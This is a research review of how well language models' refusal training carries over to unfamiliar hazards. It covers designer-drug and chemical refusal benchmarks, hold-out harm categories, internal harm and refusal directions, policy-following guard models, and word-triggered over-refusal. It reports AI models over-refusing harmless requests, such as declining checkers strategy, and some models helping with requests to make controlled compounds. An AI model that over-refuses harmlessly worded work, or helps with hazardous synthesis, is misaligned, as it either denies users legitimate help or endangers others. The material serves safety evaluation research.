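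This explanation works less well for GPT-5.5, which refused more than 90% of requests about drugs in every schedule. Since it treated mild scheduled drugs almost as strictly as severe ones, mildness is probably not why it answers questions about designer drugs. Its results better fit a model that gives weight to official status itself.

Obscurity is harder to rule out. The refusal rate excludes molecules that the model failed to identify, but a model can read a molecule's structure correctly and plan how to make it without knowing what it does in the body. Wang and colleagues do not report separately checking whether the models knew the drugs' effects. But the drugs are not completely obscure, since all 201 come from a Wikipedia list and 177 have links to Wikipedia pages.

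Some of the 201 drugs may have been in the models' safety training, because anyone who wrote safety data about drugs could have used the same Wikipedia list, and regulators have added many designer drugs to the official schedules over the years. If so, the formula above implies that the true gap is larger than the observed one.

More reasoning raised GPT-5.5's refusal rate by about 14 points on the listed targets and 17 on the designer drugs. A model with a memorized list could use the extra reasoning to work out which listed substance a structure represents, but that would not help with substances missing from the list. The similar rise on both sets is therefore some evidence that GPT-5.5 also considers what kind of molecule it has been given, unless many of the designer drugs were on its list.

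GPT-5.5 seems to rely partly on whether a drug is an established controlled substance. A blocklist alone would not explain its refusals well, because the model still refused requests about 69% of the related designer drugs, including 95% of the dissociatives (drugs related to ketamine) and 95% of the entactogens (drugs related to MDMA).

Fable 5's higher rate doesn't prove that it has a hazard concept either. It refused every peptide and PDE5 inhibitor, though neither class is scheduled, and only 29% of the piperazines, which are related to controlled drugs. The piperazine figure is uncertain because the class has only 11 molecules. In another part of the benchmark, Fable 5 refused up to 75 of 800 simple questions about molecules, such as how many rings a structure contains. Most of those refusals involved biologics, the large molecules that living things make, so it may have refused the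 peptides because they looked biological.

A better test would match each designer drug with a scheduled drug of similar strength and effect. In a separate conversation, the tester would ask the model what each drug does and keep only the pairs for which both answers were correct. The tester would also include obscure but harmless molecules to measure how often the model refuses a structure merely because it is unfamiliar. If the model still refused the scheduled drugs more often than the designer drugs, the most likely reason would be their official status or their presence in training.

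### One molecule in four notations

A molecule has many names, so it is hard to hold out under all of them. SynthRefusal shows how much the choice of name can matter, because it presents the listed molecules in four notations while keeping the request and the danger the same.

For each of the 11 models, we can subtract the refusal rate for listed targets in the least-refused notation from the rate in the most-refused notation. At high reasoning effort, this spread ranged from 0 to 33 percentage points, with a median of 9. It was 9 points for GPT-5.5 and 7 for Fable 5. Two models had almost no spread, only because one refused nearly everything and the other almost nothing.

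No notation led to the most refusals for every model and every group of substances. The ranking of notations varied across both, so a tester cannot correct a result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. A tester who uses one notation for familiar entities and another for new ones could easily mistake the effect of notation for a failure to generalize. Wang and colleagues avoid this in their index by using one notation throughout. But because they tested the designer drugs in only that notation, their results cannot show whether the models would have refused more of them in another.

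The spread could arise because a model fails to recognise a substance in one notation, or because it recognises the substance but has learned to refuse it mainly in another. If the model can identify the substance in both notations and still treats them differently, its refusal depends partly on the form of the name.

### Do models refuse molecules that merely look dangerous?

Shao and colleagues audited 22 language models in June 2026. They chose 100 risk-group compounds, which public sources label as controlled or hazardous, and 200 reference compounds from Tox21, a US programme that tests chemicals for toxic effects. Each reference compound had been through at least six laboratory tests and was inactive in all of them.

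Every model received four separate requests about each compound: to identify it; to explain what it does; to help with making, preparing or obtaining it; and to suggest a similar compound with the same function. The researchers labelled all 26,400 responses by hand.

When asked for help making, preparing or obtaining a compound, the models refused 22.1% of requests for the risk group and 6.1% for the reference group. They gave substantial help with 74.8% and 90.5% of requests, respectively. The two measures overlap slightly because a response containing both a refusal and useful help counted in both. A high rate of help is not always a failure, since the risk label comes from the sources' records and some uses of a controlled medicine are legal.

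Half the reference compounds were structurally close to known risk compounds, with a similarity between 0.40 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other half were below 0.30. If the models had refused requests because the molecules resembled hazardous ones, they should have refused more requests about the close group. They refused 5.4% of requests about the close group and 6.8% of those about the distant one.

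This helps chemists who work with harmless relatives of dangerous compounds. It also suggests that these models are not much more likely to refuse a new hazard because it resembles a known one. In SafeMolBench, where the researchers knew the training data, resemblance also explained little of the over-refusal.

The evidence is limited because the median similarity in the close group was only 0.45, so few pairs were near-identical variants of the kind designer-drug makers produce. The averages also mostly reflect a few models. Five of the 22 made 238 of the 267 refusals in the reference group, and GPT-5.4 mini alone refused 108 times. Nine models refused no reference compound, so they could not have shown a difference in either direction.

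### Does recognising a controlled substance lead to refusal?

The same audit can also test more directly whether models refuse what they recognise from official lists. When the models identified a risk-group compound, they mentioned its legal or regulatory status in 64.9% of cases. Shao and colleagues compared this with how the same model responded to another request for help with that compound.

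Across all 22 models, recognizing a compound made little difference to whether the models helped. They helped with 73.2% of the compounds whose status they had mentioned and 77.8% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 17 percentage points less help with recognized compounds to 8 points more, so a moderate effect is possible. The average also combines models that behave very differently, as the counts for three of them show.

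| Model | Helped after mentioning legal status | Helped after not mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 of 81 (2%) | 8 of 19 (42%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 76 (9%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 26 of 75 (35%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |

The two Gemini models were much less likely to help with a compound when they had mentioned its legal status. This fits Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in SynthRefusal, where it refused the most strictly controlled drugs far more often than mildly controlled ones and rarely refused designer drugs. Its refusals seem to depend heavily on a drug's legal status.

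GPT-5.5 helped about equally often in both cases. If it refused mainly because it had memorized a list of controlled substances, it should have refused more often when it could state that a compound was controlled. This is evidence against memorization as the explanation for its SynthRefusal results, although the second group has only 25 compounds. Shao and colleagues also requested the company's latest model without specifying a version, and later inferred from the dates and charges that it was GPT-5.5.

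A model may also know a compound's status without mentioning it. In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked eight models about four compounds that the law controls as precursors (ingredients for making something else). The models mentioned that a compound was a precursor in 4 of 64 responses when asked to identify it, and in 44 of 64 when asked directly. Some of those 44 answers may have been guesses, since only 7 cited a legal framework that matched the compound. To find out whether a model recognises a hazard, a tester should therefore ask directly and check the details of the answer.

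### Hazards recognised after training

Drug regulators add substances to their lists on known dates, so testers can use hazards that were officially listed after a model's training ended. Shao and colleagues could score only 39 compounds that US regulators had controlled since 2022, or about nine a year. Someone testing a model from the last few months might have two or three. Older models allow a larger test, but the results may not apply to current ones.

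Laws also lag behind the first signs of danger. A new drug may circulate for years, and doctors may publish reports of poisonings, before regulators act. A model could have learned from those reports that the drug is harmful, and a developer could have added the drug to the safety data. The date of the first public warning is therefore a better cutoff than the date of the law, although it is harder to establish.

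The tester also has to freeze every part of the system at the same date. In one test, Shao and colleagues ran their screen on 82 drugs that regulators had controlled after 2016. The models that assess a molecule's structure, properties and likely effects used only information from before 2016, but the screen could also consult a newer official list. The models and the list together flagged 77 of the drugs, and the models alone flagged 52, or 63%. The figure of 77 is a fair estimate of how well the screen handles drugs that are already listed, but 52 is closer to how well it would handle them before they are listed.

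A refusal by a commercial chatbot doesn't show that the language model itself has generalized. The company may update a guard model or a list of blocked terms long after it finishes training the language model, and a chatbot with web search can read about a hazard on the day of the first warning. The tester would need access to the model without search or filters, or at least a record of which part of the product stopped the request.

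Mirror life is a different kind of recent hazard, because scientists recognised the danger before anyone could create it. Many biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves, and chemists can make some of their mirror images. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of such mirror images. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) says that immune systems, predators and most medicines are adapted to natural molecules, so mirror bacteria could evade them and cause irreversible harm as they spread. Nobody has yet made a self-replicating mirror organism, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), and scientists called in December 2024 for a moratorium on mirror life research until they understand the risks better.

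Traditional lists of dangerous pathogens name organisms that exist, so a model trained only on those lists would not have encountered mirror bacteria. But models trained since the December 2024 warning about mirror life probably had material about it in their training data, and developers have had time to add examples to their safety data. A clean test would need a model whose safety training ended before the warning, and models that old are far weaker than today's. Mirror life is also only one hazard, so even a precise result would reveal very little about the next one that experts recognise.

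Mirror biology does provide a natural set of harmless requests. Individual mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes them as useful in medicines and diagnostic tools because they are more stable than natural molecules and provoke weaker immune reactions. A model that has learned to recognize the hazard should explain how such a medicine works but decline to help build a mirror bacterium, whereas a model that has only learned to avoid the word "mirror" in biology would refuse both requests.

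If a model agrees to help with a newly recognised hazard, the tester still has to find out why. The model may lack the relevant scientific knowledge. It may describe the danger correctly when a question points towards it, but fail to identify the danger when a user simply asks for help. Or it may recognise the danger and help anyway. The tester can distinguish these cases by asking harmless questions in separate conversations, first an open question about the consequences and then one about the specific danger. A model that raises the danger in answer to the open question, yet helps with the harmful request, has the knowledge it needs to refuse. A model that describes the danger only after a hint may fail to refuse because the request contains no such hint.

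## Does refusal learned on some hazard categories carry over to others?

Refusal carries over only partly to new hazard categories. In the clearest experiment so far, small models that had learned to refuse only harassment requests gave harmful responses to about 39% of requests involving chemical or biological harm, down from 98% before this training. Similar models trained on a broad mix of harms gave harmful responses to 10%.

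Refusal sometimes fails to carry over to a held-out category because the model does not recognise the harm, and sometimes because a company's policy forbids something that is not harmful in itself. A test that holds out whole categories counts both kinds of failure together unless the tester separates them.

### Training on one kind of harm

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse anything. This "helpful-only" model responded harmfully to 92% of 240 requests from HarmBench, a public safety test.

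They then trained copies of it on 1,000 examples each: 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe responses to harmful requests. For the broad copies, the safety examples covered many kinds of harm, from weapons to misinformation. For the narrow copies, all 500 were about harassment or all 500 were about illegal acts. The researchers screened out chemical and biological content from the harassment examples and misinformation from the illegal-acts examples, so each narrow copy's safety training was missing one of these categories.

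A larger model wrote the safe responses by criticising and revising the helpful-only model's answers according to a written set of ethical principles. The researchers used four sets, which stress consequences, duties, virtues and the subordination of AI to humans. They had one broad and two narrow copies for each set, or 12 models in total. The table shows how often the models responded harmfully, averaged over the four sets.

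| Test category | Helpful-only | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 10% | 39% (held out) | 9% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 9% | 27% | 20% (held out) |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Illegal acts | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Harassment | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Other harms | 96% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

One way to summarise the held-out results is to ask how much of the benefit of broad training the narrow training achieved:

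share carried over = (helpful-only rate − narrow rate) / (helpful-only rate − broad rate)

This comes to about 67% for chemical and biological harm (60% to 78% across the four sets of principles) and 86% for misinformation (78% to 93%). These are large effects for 500 examples about a different topic. But the narrow models still failed almost four times as often as the broad ones on chemical and biological requests, and more than twice as often on misinformation.

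The models trained only on illegal acts did about as well as the broad ones on chemical and biological requests. This may reflect direct training rather than transfer, because the researchers did not screen the illegal-acts examples for chemistry, and those examples could easily include requests about drugs or explosives. The researchers checked the category splits only for the two cells marked "held out".

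With that caution, the failure rate in the harassment column is lowest for harassment itself, higher for illegal acts and misinformation, and highest for cybercrime and for chemical and biological harm. Harassment and many other crimes have an obvious victim, whereas a technical question may not mention anyone who could be hurt. The models may have learned to refuse requests that describe ill will towards someone, rather than harmful requests in general.

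The misinformation result may have a similar explanation. The models trained on illegal acts did worst on this category, and much misinformation is legal. A model that had learned to refuse requests for help with crimes would be less likely to refuse to write a false but lawful story.

The study includes no test of over-refusal, so part of the transfer could be a general reluctance to answer. A model that refused every question that sounded dangerous would have done well on all six categories. The 500 helpful examples should have discouraged the models from refusing everything, and the narrow models did answer a separate set of questions about ethics. But neither shows whether they would answer a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as which cleaning products are unsafe to mix.

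The comparisons between sets of principles are also less certain than they appear. Among models trained only on harassment, the one with principles about consequences had the lowest overall rate of harmful responses, 18.5%, and the one with principles about subordination had the highest, 35.8%. The researchers collected five responses to each request and counted them as separate observations in their significance tests, which overstates the precision because responses to the same request tend to be similar. With just 42 chemical and biological requests and 54 about misinformation, small differences in the held-out results could easily be due to the choice of requests, though the drop from 98% to 39% is far too large to be explained that way.

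### Can a classifier find harm in a category it has not seen?

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, instead of retraining the model with a category missing. They train a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the prompt is harmful, leaving out one category, and then test the classifier on that category. This takes much less compute than retraining.

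In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used Falcon-Mamba 7B, an open model, and XSTest, which contrasts unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound similar. They trained a classifier on seven of the eight categories, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this for every category. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most categories scored close to 1, and the lowest, discrimination, scored 0.78.

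However, XSTest groups some prompts by the type of wording that makes the safe ones sound unsafe, such as homonyms (words with two meanings) and figurative language, rather than by hazard. A classifier that passes when homonyms are held out of training has handled a new kind of wording, but it may well have seen the same kinds of harm in the other seven categories. Privacy and discrimination are closer to real hazard categories, and the classifier struggled with discrimination.

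A second test used BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 actual categories of harm. Scores for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones were near the maximum. Whether this shows that the model has a general concept of harm depends on how closely the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones. If the harmful prompts are about violence and fraud and the harmless ones are about recipes and essay writing, a classifier can separate them by subject or tone, and leaving a category out of its training makes little difference. In a similar comparison, Maruyama and Pace got scores of about 0.9 from a model that had barely begun its training, which they attribute to differences in wording.

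Near-perfect scores on BeaverTails are therefore weak evidence of a general concept of harm. The XSTest scores are stronger evidence because XSTest's safe prompts are harder, even though its categories fit the question less well. A better test would hold out a true hazard category and pair each harmful prompt in it with a harmless one on the same subject.

A classifier with a high average score can also miss many harmful prompts. In a follow-up on XSTest, Bosco and Srinivasan trained the classifier on 64 labelled prompts, none from the category being tested. It scored 0.87 on average, but caught only 62.8% of harmful prompts when they set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. On familiar kinds of prompt, four labelled examples had been enough for a perfect score.

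Even a classifier that caught every harmful case would show only that the model's internal activity contains information about harm. That information might not affect whether the model refuses. The helpful-only Mistral model may have contained much of the same information, yet it answered nearly every request.

### A shared signal, separate signals or a cautious character

Refusal could spread from one category to another if the model has a signal for harm in general. Training on harassment would then connect refusal to a signal that chemical weapons also activate. If the model has a separate signal for each category, training on one should do little for refusal in the others. Refusal could also spread if training gives the model a more cautious character, which then affects how it treats every request.

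Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tried to separate the shared signal from the category-specific ones. For each of 11 categories they wrote 100 pairs of similar prompts, such as a request for a plan to grow cannabis in secret and one for a plan to grow tomatoes in secret. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction, *v*, for that category. Pairs drawn from all the categories give a general harm direction, *g*, which we can scale to length 1. Then:

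category-specific part = *v* − (*v* · *g*) *g*

The product *v* · *g* measures how far *v* points along the general direction. For example, if *v* is (3, 4) and *g* is (1, 0), the shared part is (3, 0) and the category-specific part is (0, 4).

The category-specific part might represent a kind of harm or only a subject, such as money or computers. To find out, the researchers added it to the model's activity while the model read a harmless instruction, and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. If the model started to answer yes, the added part must have carried some information about harm.

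In all three models tested, the effect was largest for hate, harassment and violence (a single category) and for adult content. It was smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy. For the other five categories, which include malware, fraud and financial advice, it was weak or absent. The order of the categories by size of effect was very similar across the models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

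The signal shared across hazard categories therefore appears to account for most of what makes a request about fraud or malware seem harmful, while hate and adult content also have signals of their own. If so, refusal learned on other categories should carry over better to fraud than to adult content. Nobody has yet tested this by retraining a model without each category in turn.

The evidence for the prediction is indirect. The researchers calculated the general direction from all 11 categories, so it is partly based on each one. A stricter test would leave out the category being tested and use the other ten. The three models had also been through their developers' safety training, which probably covered most of these categories. The breadth of that training might have produced the shared signal, so a model trained on only one category might not have it.

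Recognising harm also did not reliably lead to refusal. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding the part specific to hate and harassment raised the share of harmless instructions that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1% of them. The part specific to illegal activity raised the share judged harmful by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1% of the instructions. A model may therefore recognise a harm from an unfamiliar category and still not refuse.

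In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a refusal direction for each of 11 groups of prompts. The groups included hate speech and help with crimes, as well as requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were related but clearly different, with most pairs scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

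But strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect. The researchers tested each one on 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. Gemma 2 refused all 200 when they strengthened the hate speech direction. When they used the direction from requests beyond the model's abilities, it refused 98% of the prompts it should refuse and 97% of those it should answer. The choice of direction made more difference to how the model explained its refusals, for example by citing safety or by saying that it was not human.

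These figures come from settings strong enough to make the model refuse almost everything, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. The researchers saw broadly the same trade-off at lower strengths. They also broke the directions down into smaller features and found that many kinds of refusal share a core set of them, while other features are specific to certain styles or subjects.

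A shared refusal mechanism helps explain how training a model to refuse harassment requests could affect its responses to requests about chemical weapons. But the same mechanism could also make the model refuse harmless requests, which is another reason to include harmless requests from the held-out category in a category split.

### When does the shared harm signal appear?

Maruyama and Pace studied how harm signals develop during training. They compared 39 published versions of OLMo 3 7B, from different stages of its training, on seven categories of harm. Their study is exploratory. They posted it on the forum LessWrong, which automatically rejected it under its rule against AI-written text.

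The directions for the seven categories stayed separate. Violence, non-violent crime and financial crime stayed close to the general harm direction, while privacy stayed furthest from it and hate speech was also fairly distant. Most of this arrangement was in place within the first thousand steps of pretraining, long before any safety training. Some of it was visible at the start, before the model had learned anything about harm, so it must partly reflect shared vocabulary.

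The researchers then added directions from earlier versions of the model to the final one to see whether they changed how often it refused. Directions from the earliest versions did not work reliably. Those from about 100,000 steps onwards had modest but predictable effects, and those from versions after pretraining had much stronger ones. This suggests that pretraining builds most of the shared signal and later training connects it to refusal. That would explain why 500 examples on one subject can have broad effects, since the model would not need to learn what harm is from them.

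The final stages of training also moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to general harm. Refusal training might therefore change the shared signal as well as connect it to refusal. But the model learned many other things in those stages, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the safety examples.

The OLMo results partly match those of Park and colleagues. Both studies suggest that hate speech has a substantial component of its own and that financial crime depends more on what it shares with other harms. They differ on privacy, which was the most distinct category in OLMo but had only a small harm signal of its own in the other three models. Both findings could be right if privacy is distinct mostly in its subject matter.

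### Evidence for a change of character

Earlier researchers had found that training a model to behave badly on a narrow task can make it behave badly in general. One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and later training selects one of them. Del Pinal and colleagues wanted to know whether good behaviour learned on a narrow task also spreads, so they tested their models' moral views as well.

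They asked each model whether it would endorse 360 statements about consequences, duties, virtues and deference to authority. None of the safety training had covered such questions. The table shows how often three of the models agreed with two of these positions.

| Model | Agreed with judging by consequences | Agreed with strict duties |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 61% | 63% |
| Harassment only, principles about consequences | 84% | 32% |
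| Harassment only, principles about duties | 35% | 96% |

Training on responses to harassment requests changed how the models answered abstract questions about ethics, in the expected directions. This is good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects, but weaker evidence that a change of character caused the models to refuse chemical and biological requests. The training responses contained a lot of moral language, such as references to "inviolable dignity" and duties that hold whatever the consequences. A model could have learned to repeat this language when asked about ethics without it influencing what the model refuses.

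The differences between categories also suggest that a more cautious character isn't the whole explanation. If training on harassment had only made the models more cautious, we might expect similar failure rates in every category, but the rates were 6% on harassment and 39% on chemical and biological harm. Still, a cautious model could fail to notice the danger in a technical question, especially a model as small as this one. The most likely explanation is that the categories share a harm signal, which some activate more strongly than others, and that training also made the models somewhat more cautious in general. Testing the same models for over-refusal would show how much the caution matters.

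### Rules that no other category implies

The main objection to category splits is that some bans are conventions that a model can't infer from training on other categories. For example, some companies might forbid their models to write campaign advertisements or give personal tax advice, while others allow both.

Imagine two companies that train identical models on identical safety data, none of which mentions tax. One company forbids tax advice and the other allows it. Each model will respond to a tax question in the same way, so one of the two companies will be disappointed. No improvement in the training method can help, because the data does not contain the answer. In general, if two policies disagree on a share *d* of the requests in a test, a model that does not know which policy applies can satisfy:

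best average accuracy = 1 − *d*/2

If the test contains only tax questions like these, *d* is 1 and no model can average more than 50%. A score of 50% would not be evidence of poor generalization, because a model could exceed it only by guessing correctly.

Copyright may be a category to which refusal does not carry over. HarmBench includes copyright requests, but Del Pinal and colleagues left them out because even their broadly trained models did badly on them, as did larger models with full safety training. They suggest that their training data had too few good examples of copyright, or that the ethical principles may not handle it well. Both explanations fit the fact that copyright rules come from law, because someone reasoning only about consequences or duties would not arrive at the details of when a person may reproduce a song.

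The objection is weaker than it may seem, because few categories are purely conventional. Park and colleagues include political campaigning and personal financial advice in their list of harm categories. But their example of a harmful campaign request is for an advertisement that impersonates a candidate to mislead voters, and the matching harmless request is for an accurate advertisement. A model that had learned to refuse deception in other categories could tell these apart. Under a policy that bans all campaign material, the model should refuse both requests, and having learned to refuse deception would not be enough.

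Testers should therefore sort individual requests, not whole categories. The table gives some illustrations.

| Category | Harmful for reasons that apply elsewhere | Forbidden only under some policies |
|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | An advertisement that impersonates a candidate | An accurate advertisement for a candidate |
| Financial advice | A sales pitch for a fake pension fund | A retirement plan for a particular person |
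| Sexual content | A sexual image of a real person who has not consented | A love scene between adult characters |
| Intellectual property | Packaging for a counterfeit medicine | The full lyrics of a recent song |

It is reasonable to expect a model to refuse the requests in the middle column even if it has had no safety training on their category. Its refusal or compliance on those in the right column is little evidence of its concept of harm. Requests about chemical and biological weapons belong almost entirely in the middle column, so they are a good choice for a category split. Misinformation is more mixed, because companies disagree about how much false or one-sided content to allow.

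A model may still get some of the conventional cases right, because pretraining text includes many companies' published rules and many examples of chatbots declining to give legal or financial advice. It can learn from these what companies typically forbid and guess accordingly. This knowledge is closer to a memorized list of topics than to a hazard concept, and it would fail with a company whose rules are unusual.

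### Giving the model a written policy

Developers can tell the model the rules so that it doesn't have to guess them. Guard models in particular often receive a policy along with the content they screen. The test then measures whether the model can apply a policy it did not see in training.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, built such a test for guard models that screen images. Their SafeEditBench contains 62 pairs, each with an unsafe image and an edited copy without the unsafe part. For example, the edit might turn a weapon into a camera. People labelled every image under five policies, from very permissive to very strict.

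Under the most permissive of the five policies, all the images are safe, and under the strictest, 59% are unsafe. The strictest forbids any display of physical affection, including a couple embracing. A less strict policy allows sexually suggestive images but prohibits extreme violence. Two of the policies are close to ordinary social norms, and the researchers made some of the others deliberately strange to check whether a model follows the policy or its own defaults.

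The most permissive and the strictest policies disagree on 59% of the images. By the formula used for the two companies, a guard model can average more than 70.5% accuracy across these two policies only if it uses the policy text.

Piao and colleagues report that existing guard models did well under the policy they were trained on and far worse under new ones. Many had also lost some of their ability to follow basic instructions. The researchers blame the usual training method, in which a model learns to imitate correct verdicts under a single policy. The model can then ignore the policy text because it never changes. This is another kind of shortcut, and a test that uses only the training policy can't detect it.

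Their own system, SafeGuard-VL, first learns to describe unsafe content in about 100,000 images, without judging whether any image is allowed. It then learns by trial and error to decide whether an image breaks a given policy. The table compares it with other models on UnsafeBench, a separate public test that also has categories such as spam. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Violence | Shocking | Political | Spam | Overall |
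|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (general model) | 69.1 | 47.2 | 23.3 | 23.0 | 41.7 |
| QwenGuard 7B (guard model) | 50.0 | 74.2 | 12.2 | 3.7 | 43.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL, first stage only | 67.0 | 74.8 | 76.5 | 53.1 | 67.0 |
| SafeGuard-VL, both stages | 70.5 | 79.0 | 74.9 | 63.3 | 72.2 |

QwenGuard does much better than the general model from the same family on shocking images, but worse on political images and spam, where what counts as a violation depends heavily on a platform's rules. Safety training on one policy may therefore weaken a model's performance on categories that policy doesn't cover, though the two models may also differ in other ways.

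SafeGuard-VL started from the general model in the first row. It gained 30.5 points on this test, 25.3 of them from the first stage, in which it learned to recognise what is in an image. The second stage, in which it practised applying policies, helped most with hateful images, where the score rose from 33.8 to 50.6, and next most with spam, which is hard to define without a rule.

These results are for images, and a guard model only has to give a verdict. A chatbot also has to decide how to respond, and its users don't supply a safety policy with each question. Its developer can put the rules in the prompt or train the model on a written specification for each category, as OpenAI does. But a model most needs to infer what to refuse when nobody has thought of the hazard, because no specification covers it.

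A test with a written policy therefore measures whether the model can match a request to a rule, as in the experiments where a prompt told models to refuse questions about rivers, while a test without one measures whether the model can recognise a harm by itself. Suppose a model refuses 30% of harmful requests from a missing category without a policy and 90% with one. It evidently understands the requests well enough to apply the rule, but does not refuse unless told to. If the policy raises the rate only to 35%, the model either does not understand the requests or ignores the policy.

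A tester can also supply a policy that permits something the model normally refuses. Following the policy is usually correct for an image filter, but it would be a serious failure for a chatbot whose policy permits help with nerve agents. A model should refuse requests in harm-based categories even when the prompt claims that the rules allow them, whereas it should follow the policy on tax advice. Averaging scores across both kinds of category would give a meaningless result, because a model that obeys every policy and one that ignores every policy would each get half the test right.

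## Is the model refusing a word or the harm?

A high refusal rate on unfamiliar hazards is weak evidence that the model has a concept of hazard unless it also answers harmless requests that use the same words. In one experiment in *Safety for Whom?*, for example, researchers trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to refuse only requests for political propaganda and manipulation. Its rate of unsafe responses then fell from 26% to 0.14% on three public tests that cover much broader kinds of harm.

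After the training, the model also refused 74% of a set of 250 harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, up from 2% before. The refusal rates on harmful requests alone would suggest that refusal had carried over almost completely to new categories, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from recognising harm and how much from refusing anything that sounded risky.

### How a contrast pair works

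A contrast pair is two requests that share most of their wording but call for opposite responses. If a model refuses one and answers the other, the shared words can't explain the difference.

Suppose a book club's assistant has only one rule, which is never to give away the solution of a detective novel. Its developer trained it to refuse questions that all took the form "Who is the murderer in *Death on the Nile*?" A tester then asks about *Five Little Pigs*, which was not in the training data. The assistant should refuse to say who the murderer is but should answer "Who is the detective in *Five Little Pigs*?" An assistant that refuses any question about a detective novel will refuse both.

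That pair asks two different questions about the same title. The tester can also ask the same question about a different title, such as "Who is the murderer in *Macbeth*?" The play never hides that Macbeth is the killer, so answering spoils nothing and the assistant should answer. If it has learned to refuse any question containing the word "murderer", it will refuse this one too. The first pair would not have revealed that fault, because only one of its questions contains the word.

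The 250 harmless prompts mentioned above come from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early and widely used set of contrast pairs. It has 25 safe prompts of each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, definitions and questions about video games. Small edits to these produced 200 unsafe prompts. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person".

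The researchers read and labelled every response by hand. Some of the models had a system prompt, instructions the developer places before the conversation.

| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused | Unsafe prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 22% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 16% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6% | 2% | 97.5% |
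| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 10% | 9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1% | 1% | 23.5% |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt would rank first on the last column alone. With that prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 safe prompts about settings such as games and sport, even though its replies usually acknowledged that the setting was fictional. Without the system prompt, it still declined to help a user beat their partner at checkers, on the grounds that strategies for "beating someone" were inappropriate.

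Röttger and colleagues attribute these mistakes to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to particular words. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during Llama 2's safety training, but they could not check because the data is secret. They also warn that XSTest is better at revealing specific weaknesses than at ruling them out, because a model that passes may still fail on words the test doesn't include.

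### Making a word into a trigger

*Refuse without Refusal* reports an experiment in which the researchers controlled which words appeared with refusal in training, which outsiders could not do for Llama 2. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests, each containing one of the keywords "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". In the baseline version, every reply explained why the request was harmful but contained no stock refusal.

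They then made five more versions, each with a stock refusal added to the start of the replies for one keyword, about 51 of the 256 replies. The other replies, the requests and the explanations stayed the same, so any difference between versions must come from the added sentences. They tested every version on 50 harmless queries per keyword. The table shows the share of queries that the model answered. The last column is the average for the four versions that had refusals for a different keyword.

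| Keyword in the harmless query | No stock refusals | Stock refusals for this keyword | Stock refusals for another keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 83% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 66% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 89% |

The drop for "money" is the largest, at 24 points, but only 6 of those points are specific to that keyword. When the refusals were for any other keyword, the model still answered only 42% of harmless money queries. The effect specific to "kill" is about as small, and 6 points is only three queries out of 50.

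Taken together, the results are still convincing. For each of the five keywords, the version that targeted it answered the fewest harmless queries containing it, out of the five versions with stock refusals. If the choice of keyword made no difference, this would happen for all five about once in 3,000 times. The specific effect averages about 11 points, so the refusals made each keyword a partial trigger. For four of the five keywords, the model still answered most harmless queries containing it.

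The experiment does not fully separate the effect of a word from the effect of its topic. Harmful requests that contain "drug" also share a topic, and the model may have linked refusal to both. Testing harmless queries about medicines that avoid the word would show how much the word itself matters.

The stock sentence may also matter more because it is always the same than because it is a refusal. When the researchers instead began every reply to a harmful request with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered 44% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 39% with a stock refusal and 71% with no fixed opening. With fifteen differently worded refusals, it answered 55%. A model seems to easily associate a fixed opening with superficial features of a request, and varying the opening solves only part of the problem.

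### How much does a single word matter?

Models trained by their own developers are sensitive to single words too. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so the fall was not just chance variation.

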